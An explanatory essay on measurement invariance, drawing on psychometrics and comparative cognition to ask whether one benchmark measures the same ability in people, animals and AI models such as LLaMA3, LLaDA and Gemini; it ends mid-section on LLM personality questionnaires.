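# Whether one behavioural test measures the same ability in very different minds: measurement invariance, animal cognition and AI systems

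## What a behavioural test is meant to measure

A behavioural test scores a system only on what it does. School examinations, intelligence tests, puzzle boxes for crows and question sets for AI models are all examples. Because such a test needs only inputs and outputs, researchers can in principle give the same one to a child, a chimpanzee and a computer program. But the same score may not mean the same thing in each case. Psychologists who compare groups of people and researchers who compare species faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model.

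LLaMA3 8B and LLaDA 8B are language models of about equal size, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict text that is missing or still to come. Both process text as tokens, single units that can be whole words, parts of words or short strings of digits. They differ in how they produce an answer. LLaMA3 writes from left to right, one token at a time, with each choice depending on the tokens before it. Nearly all well-known models work this way, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, and every position can influence every other. Its training blanks out a random share of the tokens in a text and adjusts the network until it predicts them well. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* describes this method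 for LLaDA's successor.

According to *LLaDA*, a summary of the diffusion model's results, LLaDA scores 65.9 per cent and LLaMA3 65.4 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. These scores show that both models chose the right option on about two thirds of the questions, but any further conclusion about either model needs an argument. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, the same summary gives LLaDA 70.7 and LLaMA3 53.1. The two results do not contradict each other, since MMLU is mostly not about arithmetic. But anyone who had read the near-tie on MMLU as a sign of equal general ability would have expected closer scores on GSM8K.

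### Items, constructs and abilities

Psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, has a vocabulary for this situation. An item is a single question or task within a test. A construct is the attribute that testers want to measure, such as numerical reasoning. Testers can't observe numerical reasoning directly, so they infer it from performance on items. An ability known only in this way is called a latent ability. A test is a fixed collection of items with a rule for scoring them, which AI researchers call a benchmark. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in the draft textbook *AI Measurement Science*, match the two vocabularies term by term, so that the model corresponds to the test-taker and its accuracy to the number of correct answers.

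The simplest account of how an ability produces answers is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It places a test-taker's ability θ and an item's difficulty β on one scale and gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The chance of success rises to about 73 per cent if ability is one unit higher and falls to about 27 per cent if it is one unit lower. Truong and Koyejo show that if this model holds, the number of correct answers contains all the information the test offers about a test-taker's ability, so knowing which items they got right adds nothing. Equal scores on the same items would then indicate equal abilities, apart from chance variation.

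This convenient result holds only if every item depends on the same ability, to the same degree, and has the same difficulty for everybody. If a question were harder for LLaDA than for an equally able LLaMA3 because the two models produce text differently, that question would have two difficulties, and the equation allows only one.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a test score. A mark in a driving-theory exam, for example, is good evidence of how well someone knows road signs but poor evidence of how well they steer. Truong and Koyejo prefer a stricter definition by the Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. On this view a test is either valid or not, regardless of what evidence anyone has. A researcher comparing unlike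 systems needs much the same facts under either definition. Differences in subject knowledge might cause the score differences among models of one kind, while differences in how much of the test leaked into the training text cause them among models of another kind. Evidence that the test works within the first kind would then be no evidence that it works within the second.

Performance is what a system does under given test conditions, and competence is what it is able to do. A pupil who multiplies well will do badly on a printed test if he has left his glasses at home, and a pupil who can't multiply will do well if he has seen the answer sheet. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, made a related distinction between evaluating AI systems for what they do and for what they are able to do or to learn. Most AI evaluation at the time was of the first, task-oriented kind, which he thought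 reasonable for specialised systems. For a system with general abilities, it leaves open the more interesting question of what the system is able to do or to learn.

### AI models as test-takers

With an AI model, it is not always obvious what counts as the test-taker and what counts as the test conditions. The model itself has an architecture, which is the design of its computation. Most current language models are transformers, including LLaMA3 and LLaDA, which write in different ways. A transformer that writes from left to right can, at each new token, draw directly on every earlier token, giving more weight to some than to others. A state-space model reads the text in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, which it updates at each token, so the summary must contain anything it will need later.

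A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before it gives its answer. In one example from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of working on a visual puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots a reasoning model as several connected points, one for each level of reasoning effort, in effect treating it as several test-takers.

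The harness is the software around a model that presents tasks to it, manages its memory and tools, and records its answers. In late 2025 the developer Poetiq published a harness that put Gemini 3 Pro through repeated rounds of proposing and checking solutions. Chollet and colleagues report that, with the same underlying model, accuracy on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, rose from 31 to 54 per cent, and the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Which accuracy figure is closer to the model's competence depends on whether one counts the rounds of checking as outside help or as a fair chance to show what the model can do, and one cannot decide that from the scores alone.

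### Three uses of a score

People put scores to different uses, and much confusion about testing AI comes from sliding between them.

One use is as a record of what a system did. Hernández-Orallo writes the usual kind of record as a weighted average,

Φ = Σ p(μ) · E[R(μ)],

where R(μ) is the system's result on problem μ, E[R(μ)] the result to expect from it over repeated attempts, and p(μ) the weight that the problem carries. Given the problems, the weights and the harness, such a statement is true or false of any system whatever. It would be just as true of a coin that somebody tossed to choose the answers.

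A score may also be used to rank models, and the ranking then depends on how much weight the test gives each kind of question. Suppose that one model answers 80 per cent of knowledge questions and 40 per cent of logic questions correctly, and a rival does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, they tie at 60 per cent. If knowledge questions make up three fifths of the test, the first model leads by 64 to 56, though neither model has changed. The example is invented, but Truong and Koyejo argue that real benchmarks are rarely homogeneous and that two models with identical averages may excel at different things. This hardly matters to a buyer whose own work resembles the benchmark, because the buyer can use the ranking to see which model gets more of that work right and does not need to know how each model does it.

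The ambitious use of a test is measurement, where the score stands for an ability that the system has and that should also show up in other tasks. Truong and Koyejo explain the difference between scoring and measuring with a thermometer. The height of the mercury is a score, and people trust it as a measure of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. This example can be extended to a second thermometer that has the same design and markings but is filled with alcohol. Both thermometers would distinguish a warm day from a cold one, but alcohol expands more than mercury for the same warming, so equal heights in the two would mean different temperatures.

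A test can be used to record or rank two systems' answers even if it works differently in each. Using it to compare their abilities assumes that ability and answers are related in the same way in both systems, which is roughly what psychometricians call measurement invariance. A similar problem arises when researchers compare language models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better). Perplexity is not strictly a behavioural measure, because it uses the model's probabilities and not only its answers. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that perplexity is informative within one family of diffusion models but can mislead across families. At 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), one type of diffusion model had worse perplexity than its left-to-right and masked-diffusion rivals but beat both on the maths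 benchmark GSM8K.

### The claim that architecture does not matter

Behavioural tests need no access to a system's internals, so it seems they should still work if the architecture changes. Testers could give questions to whatever replaces the transformer and mark its answers. Hernández-Orallo calls this black-box evaluation, since the result comes exclusively from observed behaviour. He contrasts it with white-box evaluation, in which an analyst works out from the program itself how well it will perform. He noted in 2016 that white-box analysis was becoming difficult, if not impossible, as AI systems grew more complex, which is one reason to test behaviour instead.

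Many abilities seem to consist in what a system can do, whatever it is made of, and this is a better argument for behavioural tests than convenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of wings, which are extended digits in bats, derive from a forelimb in birds and grow out of the exoskeleton in insects. All of them produce lift, and anyone can find out whether an animal can fly by watching it. Something similar may hold for minds. Teachers mark examinations without knowing anything about their pupils' brains. Western scrub jays and cuttlefish both appear to keep track of what food they have found, where and when, although their lineages diverged more than 550 million years ago. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, use the term "cognition thesis" for the general view that cognition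 can emerge from many structurally distinct systems if their parts are arranged in the right way. If that is so, a test tied to one kind of structure would be a poor test of cognition.

ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of the puzzles mentioned above, comes close to this ideal of a neutral test. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues describe the tasks as requiring no language or specialised knowledge, only notions that children acquire very early, such as objecthood and elementary arithmetic. These tests have been taken by people, commercial language models, a diffusion model, and a 76,000-parameter network that had no training before it was given the puzzle it had to solve.

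Running the test requires only inputs and outputs, but interpreting the score may require more. People can see flight, but they have to infer that a test-taker has discovered a rule, and inferring this from a correct grid depends on assumptions about how the test-taker produced it. With pupils, these assumptions mostly go unnoticed because teacher and pupils share a body plan, a language and the experience of a human childhood. The encyclopedia's entry quotes the primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call on the general problem: "the exact same behavior may be underlain by very different cognitive mechanisms".

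The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) shows how the same test score can reflect different abilities in a machine and a person. HRM is a brain-inspired network of 27 million parameters, with one slow module for planning and one fast module for details. Its developers reported a score of 41 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, then ran it on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 per cent. The foundation's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that an ordinary transformer of the same size, with the rest of the system unchanged, matched HRM's design in the simplest setting and otherwise came within about five points. Most of the score came from other parts of the system, chiefly training on the example pairs from the test tasks themselves. This was not cheating, because the answers stayed hidden. But HRM does not use the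 examples when it answers. It receives a grid and an identifying number for the puzzle, and must have learned in training which transformation belongs to that number. A person who solved 32 per cent of the puzzles could try a new one at once, whereas HRM can do nothing with a puzzle whose number it has not met in training.

A defender of behavioural testing could fairly reply that an outsider could have found HRM's limitation without seeing its code, by giving it an unfamiliar puzzle with no further training. But the outsider would have needed a reason to try this, and ARC Prize knew what to look for because it had the code. ARC Prize (2025), an analysis of that year's results, describes a milder case. Gemini 3 Deep Think's written working referred to colours by the benchmark's own number code, although the instructions had never mentioned colours. The testers took this as a strong sign that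 the model had seen such puzzles in training, but could not tell how much that had helped. This evidence was in the model's output, but in a part that the score ignores.

A more careful version of the claim is therefore that behaviour is sufficient if testers collect enough of the right kind. The dispute is over whether anyone can identify the right kind without knowing something about how the system works or how it learned.

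### Two fields with experience

Psychometrics is one of two disciplines that have long worked on this problem. It has large numbers of test-takers who are much alike, and it has developed statistical methods for detecting when a test treats groups of them differently. Truong and Koyejo hold that benchmarks are tests in the full psychometric sense and that these methods apply to them directly. They concede that AI models have no natural population to sample from, so researchers can only test the models they happen to pick. They also concede that a model may give the same answer every time, which is hard to reconcile with equations about the chance of a correct answer, and that "reasoning" in a machine has much less theory behind it than intelligence or anxiety in people.

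Comparative cognition, the study of cognition across species, has few test subjects, and they differ greatly and cannot explain their behaviour. Researchers rely mainly on experiments in which they change one feature of the task or remove a possible cue, then see whether the success or failure persists. They learned to do this partly from cases such as Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unwitting signals. Voudouris and colleagues argue that because AI research borrows tests that psychologists designed for humans, it now runs the same two risks of crediting a system with a capacity it lacks and denying it one it has.

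Animals share ancestry with the people who test them. Chimpanzees and humans had a common ancestor six to eight million years ago, so when both species use tools, shared inheritance is a plausible explanation. A language model has no such ancestry, but it is trained on human text, which in some cases includes the text of the tests.

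## The formal condition for comparing two groups on one test

Suppose one group of pupils averages 60 marks on an arithmetic test and another averages 50. The first group may be better at arithmetic, or the two groups may be equally good and the second may be losing marks because the questions are wordy and its pupils are reading them in a foreign language. Hirschfeld and von Brachel point out that a difference in average scores can come from either source unless the relation between the construct (here, arithmetic ability) and the score is stable across the groups. Measurement invariance is the formal version of that requirement.

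Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave a definition that is still in use, and credited it to the Dutch psychometrician Gideon Mellenbergh. Let X be the score, θ the latent ability and g the group. A test is measurement invariant if, for every ability and every group,

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ).

The vertical bar means "given", and F(X | θ) is the distribution of scores among test-takers of ability θ, or how often they obtain each possible score. The equation requires this distribution to be the same among test-takers of that ability who belong to group g. Meredith proved the equivalent statement that score and group are statistically independent among test-takers of equal ability. When the condition holds, a teacher who knew a pupil's exact ability could not predict the score any better by learning the pupil's group.

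The condition allows the groups to differ in ability, so if one group is better at arithmetic, an invariant test will give it a higher average. But equally able people in both groups must have the same distribution of scores, not only the same average. Meredith explained why this matters when a test decides who gets a job or a university place. Suppose that applicants need 70 marks, and that two groups of applicants, all with the same ability, both average 60. Luck on the day gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 marks in the first group and 10 in the second. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2 per cent of the first group will get in, against about 16 per cent of the second.

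Meredith had attributes such as sex, ethnicity and age in mind, but the definition applies to any groups, including two species or two families of AI models. But each result holds only for the grouping the researcher examined. A test that is invariant between men and women may not be invariant once the researcher also divides each sex by age.

Researchers cannot check the equation directly because they cannot observe θ. Instead, they assume a model of how ability produces scores, estimate its parameters in each group, and test whether the parameters are equal.

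### The factor model and four levels of invariance

The usual model for scores with many possible values is a straight line:

x = ν + λθ + ε.

Here x is the score on an item, which in intelligence testing is often a whole subtest. The intercept ν is the average score of test-takers whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. The factor loading λ is how many marks one extra unit of ability adds. The error ε covers everything else that affects the score, including luck and skills that only this item requires. If ν is 10 and λ is 2, test-takers of ability 0 average 10 marks and those of ability 1 average 12.

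Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis applies this model to several groups at once. If the model holds, then within any one group the average score on item i is

νᵢ + λᵢκ,

where κ is the group's average ability. The covariance between items i and j, which measures how far their scores rise and fall together, is

λᵢλⱼφ,

where φ is the variance of ability in the group. The analyst finds the parameter values that best reproduce the averages and covariances in the data, and the chi-square statistic measures the mismatch that remains. Since ability has no natural zero or unit, the analyst also has to set a scale, usually by fixing the average ability in one group at 0 and its variance at 1.

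The analyst then requires more of the model to be equal across the groups at each stage. The first stage, configural invariance, requires only that the same items depend on the same abilities in both groups. An arithmetic test would fail this stage if its items reflected a single ability in adults but two separate abilities, reading and calculation, in children. If the test passes, the analyst may conclude that it has the same structure in both groups, but can't yet compare how much ability they have.

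Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that a unit of ability adds the same number of marks on a given item in each group. Researchers can then compare how widely ability varies within the groups and how it relates to other things, such as whether it rises as quickly with each year of schooling. They still cannot compare average abilities, because an item might give everybody in one group a fixed number of extra marks.

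Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, which rules out the bonus. Any difference between the groups' average scores on an item must then come from a difference in ability, so the analyst can compare average abilities. Beaujean and Sheng (2014), in *Assessing the Flynn Effect in the Wechsler Scales*, use temperature scales to illustrate unequal loadings and intercepts. Kelvin and Rankine share a zero but have degrees of different size, which corresponds to unequal loadings. Fahrenheit and Rankine have degrees of the same size but different zeros, which corresponds to unequal intercepts.

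Strict invariance also requires equal error variances, which excludes cases like the university applicants above, where equally able groups had the same average score but one group's scores were noisier. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat strict invariance as necessary for comparing constructs, while many researchers accept scalar invariance as sufficient for comparing group averages. Even strict invariance in the factor model is not quite the condition in Meredith's definition. Factor analysis checks averages and covariances for each group as a whole, whereas the definition concerns the full distribution of scores at every level of ability. Meredith thought that a test with strict invariance would almost certainly have equal averages and variances across groups at each level of ability, but he called this an assertion and did not claim to have proved it.

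### Testing the fit

Each added constraint makes the model less flexible, so its fit can only stay the same or get worse. The analyst tests whether the fit worsens by more than chance would explain. If the new constraints are true, the increase in chi-square follows a known distribution that depends on the number of constraints added. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, gives this number as the difference in degrees of freedom between the constrained and unconstrained models.

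Meredith applied the test to data from 86 women and 71 men, about 53 years old, who had taken twelve cognitive tests as part of long-running studies at Berkeley. One model gave both sexes the same loadings and error variances but allowed sex differences in some tests' averages that the shared abilities did not explain. It fitted well, with a chi-square of 143.3 on 129 degrees of freedom. When Meredith required the shared abilities to explain all the sex differences in averages, chi-square rose to 191.1 on 137 degrees of freedom. If the eight added constraints were true, chi-square would rise by more than about 15.5 only one time in twenty. It rose by 47.8, so scalar invariance failed.

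The Information subtest, which tests general knowledge, was among those with an unexplained sex difference. Meredith was almost certain that this difference arose because the men in the sample were more educated than the women. An item can work differently in two groups without being faulty if it also depends on something other than the ability the analyst has in mind, and the groups differ in that other thing. Meredith argued that most item bias probably arises this way.

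In very large samples, the chi-square test rejects a model for trivial differences, so analysts also look at several other fit indices. Beaujean and Sheng, for example, wanted values of at least 0.95 on two indices that compare the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and at most 0.06 and 0.08 on two indices of the remaining mismatch between model and data. They judged the model by whether most of the indices met these cut-offs. The cut-offs are conventions, and an analyst who uses different ones may reach a different verdict on the same data.

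If a test fails at some stage, the analyst can look for the items responsible. Cheung lists three common methods, the oldest of which uses modification indices. A modification index estimates how far chi-square would fall if the analyst released one constraint. Beaujean and Sheng released the constraint with the largest index, provided that the index exceeded 3.84 and the release made theoretical sense. They then refitted the model, repeating these steps until the fit was adequate. The result is partial invariance, in which some items have separate parameters for each group and the rest are held equal to link the groups. Researchers disagree about how many items must remain equal, and Beaujean and Sheng cite proposals ranging from a single item to a majority.

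Sočan's *Beyond Scalar Invariance* shows that comparing two individuals from different groups by their scores requires more than comparing the groups does. Besides scalar invariance, the groups must have equal average abilities and equal omega coefficients, which measure how reliable the total score is. This is because every score is partly luck, and an unusually high score probably includes some good luck. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.8 in two groups, one averaging 100 and the other 80. The best estimate for an individual lies four fifths of the way from the group's average to the individual's score, so someone who scores 110 has an estimate of 108 in the stronger group and 104 in the weaker one. Meredith's condition concerns how scores depend on ability, but people who use tests infer ability from scores, and that inference also depends on who else is in the group.

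### Items with right and wrong answers

A straight line is a poor model for an item with only two outcomes, because at some abilities it would predict success rates below zero or above 100 per cent. Item response theory uses an S-shaped curve instead. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, tried both approaches on mood ratings from Minnesota and China. Either approach can put two groups on a common scale only if at least some of the items are invariant.

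The two-parameter logistic model extends the Rasch model by giving each item its own discrimination, a, alongside its difficulty, β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − β)).

Discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. A test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73 per cent of the time if *a* is 1 and 88 per cent if *a* is 2. If *a* is fixed at 1 for every item, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* lists both models as standard for AI benchmarks with answers scored only as right or wrong.

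An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing it depending on their group. DIF is a failure of measurement invariance in a single item. The groups are usually demographic, but *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation, applies DIF to 6,005 ways of presenting questions to language models.

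DIF is uniform if the item is equally discriminating in both groups but harder in one, so that it favours the same group at every ability. DIF is non-uniform if the discrimination differs. For example, if an item has difficulty 0 in both groups but a discrimination of 1 in group A and 2 in group B, 73 per cent of A and 88 per cent of B pass at ability 1. At ability −1 the advantage is reversed, with 27 per cent of A and 12 per cent of B passing.

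Difficulty corresponds roughly to the intercept in the factor model and discrimination to the loading, but more error also lowers discrimination. One can picture a right-or-wrong item as a hidden continuous score that counts as correct above some threshold. Error in that score blurs the threshold, which flattens the curve. Meredith stated without proof that, under this picture, the items have the same curves in every subgroup if and only if the hidden scores are strictly invariant. Scalar invariance is therefore less useful for school-type tests and benchmarks than for questionnaires with long rating scales. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) similarly conclude in *Does strict invariance matter?* that the common belief that scalar invariance permits comparisons of averages on such items is only partly true.

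### A worked example

Suppose a test has ten items, all with discrimination 1. In group A, every item has difficulty 0. In group B, six items have difficulty 0 and four have difficulty 1, perhaps because those four contain a word that members of B rarely meet. A member of A with ability 0 has a 50 per cent chance of passing each item, so their expected score is 5.0. A member of B with the same ability has a 50 per cent chance on six items but only a 27 per cent chance on the other four, so their expected score is 6 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.27, or about 4.1, which is nearly a whole mark lower. A member of B needs an ability of about 0.4 to have an expected score of 5.

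The odds ratio expresses this kind of DIF in one number. The odds of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. On each of the four items, the odds at ability 0 are 0.50/0.50 = 1 for A and 0.27/0.73 = 0.37 for B, so the ratio is about 2.7. The ratio is the same at every other ability, because in this model each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds by e, about 2.72.

Real analysts do not know anyone's ability. The Mantel–Haenszel method uses the total score as a substitute. The analyst sorts test-takers by total score and, at each score, counts how many in each group passed and failed the item under study. The estimated odds ratio is

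Σ (A passed × B failed / N) ÷ Σ (A failed × B passed / N),

where N is the number of test-takers with that score and the sums run over all scores. A value of 1 indicates no DIF, and a value above 1 indicates that the item favours A. The method suits uniform DIF. With an item like the one whose curves cross, A's advantage among weak test-takers can cancel B's among strong ones, and the ratio may come out near 1.

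Matching on total scores also brings the faulty items into the comparison. In the example, members of B who score 5 are on average more able than members of A who score 5, because they have overcome four harder items. The expected results among test-takers with a score of exactly 5 follow from the model:

| Test-takers matched on | Items | A passes | B passes | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of 0 | the six unchanged items | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
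| Ability of 0 | the four harder items | 50% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Total score of 5 | the six unchanged items | 50% | 61% | 0.64 |
| Total score of 5 | the four harder items | 50% | 34% | 2.0 |

The four harder items now look less unfair than they are, and the six sound items appear to favour B. If the analyst matches test-takers on the six sound items plus the item under study, the ratio for each of the four harder items returns to 2.7.

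### The anchor problem

To do this, the analyst has to know which items work alike in both groups. The items assumed to do so, which are used to put the groups on one scale, are called anchor items. The analyst cannot identify them from the test data alone, as the same example shows. Suppose the two groups have the same range of abilities. An analyst who chooses the six items as anchors concludes that the groups are equally able and that the other four items are one unit too hard for B. An analyst who chooses the four as anchors concludes that B is one unit less able and that the other six items are one unit too easy for it. Both accounts predict the same pass rates, because the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding more test-takers would not help to choose between them.

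Most analysts would prefer the account with six sound items because they expect most items to work as intended. That expectation is sensible if DIF has unrelated causes, such as an occasional unfamiliar word, but much less so if one cause affects most of the test.

In the extreme case, all ten items are one unit harder for B. The results are then identical to those of a fair test on which B is one unit less able, and no DIF statistic shows a problem, because methods that compare items with one another cannot detect bias that all the items share. The pupils at the start of this section, who read every question in a foreign language, are in this position. A researcher could discover the bias only by using evidence from outside the test, for instance by translating the questions and seeing whether the gap closes.

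This is a serious limitation for comparisons between very different minds. A chimpanzee and a child, or two AI systems with different architectures, may differ most in how they handle features that every item shares, such as the apparatus, the instructions or the answer format. DIF methods can find individual items that are biased against one of them, but they cannot establish that the test as a whole is fair.

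### IQ gains across generations

In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn reported that Dutch conscripts of 1982 had scored about 20 IQ points higher on average than those of 1952. Researchers have found such gains in many countries and call them the Flynn effect. Measurement invariance matters here because a higher score could mean that later generations have more of the same ability or that the tests have become easier for some other reason. A vocabulary item, for instance, becomes easier if its word has come into everyday use.

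Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, used multi-group factor analysis to compare generations on five intelligence tests. They analysed original Dutch data from an adult intelligence scale (1967 to 1999), an aptitude test (1984 to 1995) and a children's test (1982 to 1993), and reanalysed two sets of published results. If the tests had been invariant, researchers could have attributed the score gains between generations to increases in the latent abilities the tests were meant to measure. Wicherts and colleagues concluded that invariance across generations was untenable. Some but not all subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that people of equal latent ability from different generations would get different average scores on them.

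People in the later samples got more answers right, and their abilities may also have risen. But the rise in scores does not directly measure any rise in ability.

Beaujean and Sheng later tried to estimate the gains using only the parts of a test that stayed comparable. They studied every edition up to 2008 of the Wechsler intelligence scales for preschool children, schoolchildren and adults. Publishers rescale each edition to the same average, which hides any change, so Beaujean and Sheng used the conversion tables to recover raw scores. They then fitted a one-factor model, treating the editions as groups. The share of invariant loadings and intercepts ranged from about 52 per cent for seven-year-olds on the school scale to 10 per cent for two age groups on the preschool scale. In those two groups, nothing was invariant between the second and third editions. The estimated gain was 0.44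 IQ points a year overall, 0.73 on the school scale and 0.30 on the adult scale.

These estimates are weaker evidence about generations than the Dutch study because the content of the subtests also changed between editions, so non-invariance could come from the new questions as well as the new test-takers. Where only a tenth of the parameters link the editions, the estimated gain also depends heavily on whether those parameters were chosen correctly.

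The Dutch result is more informative for comparing unlike systems. Invariance failed even though the test-takers shared a species, a country and a language and were at most a few decades apart. There is little reason to assume invariance between people and language models, which have failed similar checks.

### Whether a valid comparison requires invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state the orthodox view that measurement invariance is necessary for valid comparisons between populations. They apply it to comparisons of AI models with each other and with people. They argue that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the two groups. Several researchers who compare countries by questionnaire reject this view. Full invariance across many countries is very rare, so strictly requiring it would rule out much of their field.

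Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that a main source of non-invariance is the arithmetic of closed-ended scales. Answers on a scale with fixed ends have less room to vary when a group's average is close to one end. For example, a yes-or-no question has a variance of 0.25 if half of a country says yes and 0.09 if nine tenths do. Items that hardly vary can't covary much, so loadings may differ between two countries even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. Methodologists tend to take such differences as a sign that people in different cultures understand the questions differently.

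This is a good objection to the linear factor model but a weaker one to the definition of invariance, because Meredith's condition does not assume a linear relationship between ability and score. A logistic model has a floor and a ceiling, so two groups can have very different averages and covariances even when their item curves are the same. Someone comparing test-takers near the top of a scale should therefore distrust a linear analysis that rejects invariance and use a model that fits the scale.

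In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reply that several of the arguments are conceptually and statistically incorrect. One of their objections concerns the difference between reflective and formative measurement. In reflective measurement the construct causes the answers, as arithmetic ability causes correct sums. In formative measurement the items make up the construct, as the prices of selected goods make up a cost-of-living index. The index is still sound if bread and petrol prices move together in one country and separately in another. Welzel and colleagues treat their index of values as formative, which would make factor analysis largely irrelevant. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's group gives too little theoretical reason for doing so and ignores the difficulty of validating such an index. In a rejoinder, *Against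 the Mainstream*, Welzel and colleagues stand by their claim. They describe non-invariance as an arithmetic artefact of differing group averages, and support this with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration.

The formative reading can also be applied to AI benchmarks, but the score is then a record of performance, not a measurement of an underlying ability.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, go further, arguing that invariance is unnecessary even when researchers are studying a latent variable. They point out that non-invariance is a statistical interaction, in which the difference between groups varies from item to item. Medical researchers similarly report a drug's average effect even when it helps some patients more than others. An average difference between groups over a set of items is just as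 well defined.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke also see drawbacks in removing items that function differently across groups. If the difference is relevant to the construct, as when a vocabulary test contains words that one group knows less well, dropping those items makes the test worse. With partial invariance, each pair of groups may also be compared on different items, so that Poland and Germany are compared on one set of questions and Poland and Austria on another. They consider this a greater threat to validity than the non-invariance it was meant to correct.

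Robitzsch and Lüdtke's central claim, applied to the ten-item example, is that no statistical rule determines how far B is behind A. The gap is zero if the six items are the anchors, one unit if the four items are, and 0.4 if the analyst averages over all ten. They argue that this ambiguity is unavoidable once invariance fails, and that there is no support for preferring partial invariance to its rivals. They even defend fitting a model with equal item parameters when the analyst knows it is wrong, because every comparison then uses the same items.

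In a 2024 article, the personality psychologists David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner also doubt the premises behind the requirement. Bratt's *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* recommends treating invariance as valuable but not strictly necessary, and allows composite scores for some descriptive comparisons between countries.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the items are fixed. If a researcher wants to know how two countries differ on one established questionnaire, the average gap of 0.4 is a legitimate answer and does not require invariance. But the figure applies only to that mix of items. With eight of the harder items and two of the others, the gap would be 0.8, even though nobody's ability had changed. A researcher who wants to predict how the groups will do on new tasks needs to know why the four items are harder for B and how common such items are elsewhere. Comparisons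 of animals or AI systems usually have this second aim, since few people care about the puzzle box or the question set itself. The critics have shown that a comparison can still be meaningful when invariance fails, but the failure limits what the comparison is about.

### Differences between individuals and processes within them

When invariance holds, it is evidence about differences among test-takers. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that such differences need not reveal the process within any one individual. A relationship between two variables across people can even be the reverse of the relationship within one person. For example, the faster typists in a typing pool may make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, even though any one typist who speeds up will make more.

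Factor models and item response models use the first kind of information. A model with a single arithmetic ability may describe well why some pupils score higher than others, even if no single quantity in a pupil's head produces the answers. For the same reason, two groups can meet the conditions for invariance while solving the problems in different ways. Suppose one group adds by counting and another recalls sums from memory. Larger numbers take longer to count, and people practise them less often, so the same sums may be equally hard for both groups. The item parameters could then agree closely, even though the groups would perform quite differently on a task that prevented counting.

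The methods also need many test-takers in each group, because they analyse how scores vary from one test-taker to another. A single horse or language model has a score on each item but provides no such variation.

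## People and language models on the same questionnaires and exams

People taking a personality inventory rate how well each statement describes them, usually on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The best-known inventories score the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An item is forward-keyed if agreeing with it raises the trait score, as "I worry about things" does for neuroticism. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it lowers the neuroticism score. Before averaging the answers, the scorer flips those to reverse-keyed items, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2.

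Suppose a language model answers 4 ("agree") to every item on a five-point neuroticism questionnaire in which half the items are reverse-scored. Half its answers stay at 4, the other half become 2, and the average is 3, the middle of the scale. A person of average neuroticism might also score 3, but by giving middling answers throughout, whereas the model answered "agree" both to items about worrying and to items about staying calm.

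Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have long since replaced. They measured "agree bias" by flipping the scores on the reverse-keyed items and subtracting their average from the average on the forward-keyed items. A model that always answers 4 scores 2, and a consistent respondent scores about 0. On a 50-item inventory, just over a million people averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models about 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than 89 per cent of people's, which is unusual but within the human range.

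### Where invariance failed

A test of measurement invariance needs variation among test-takers, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same answers to most items each time, even when Sühr and colleagues raised the randomness of the models' output. The researchers therefore gave each model 100 short personas, such as a vegan with a marketing job who does yoga every day, and had it complete a 60-item inventory as each one.

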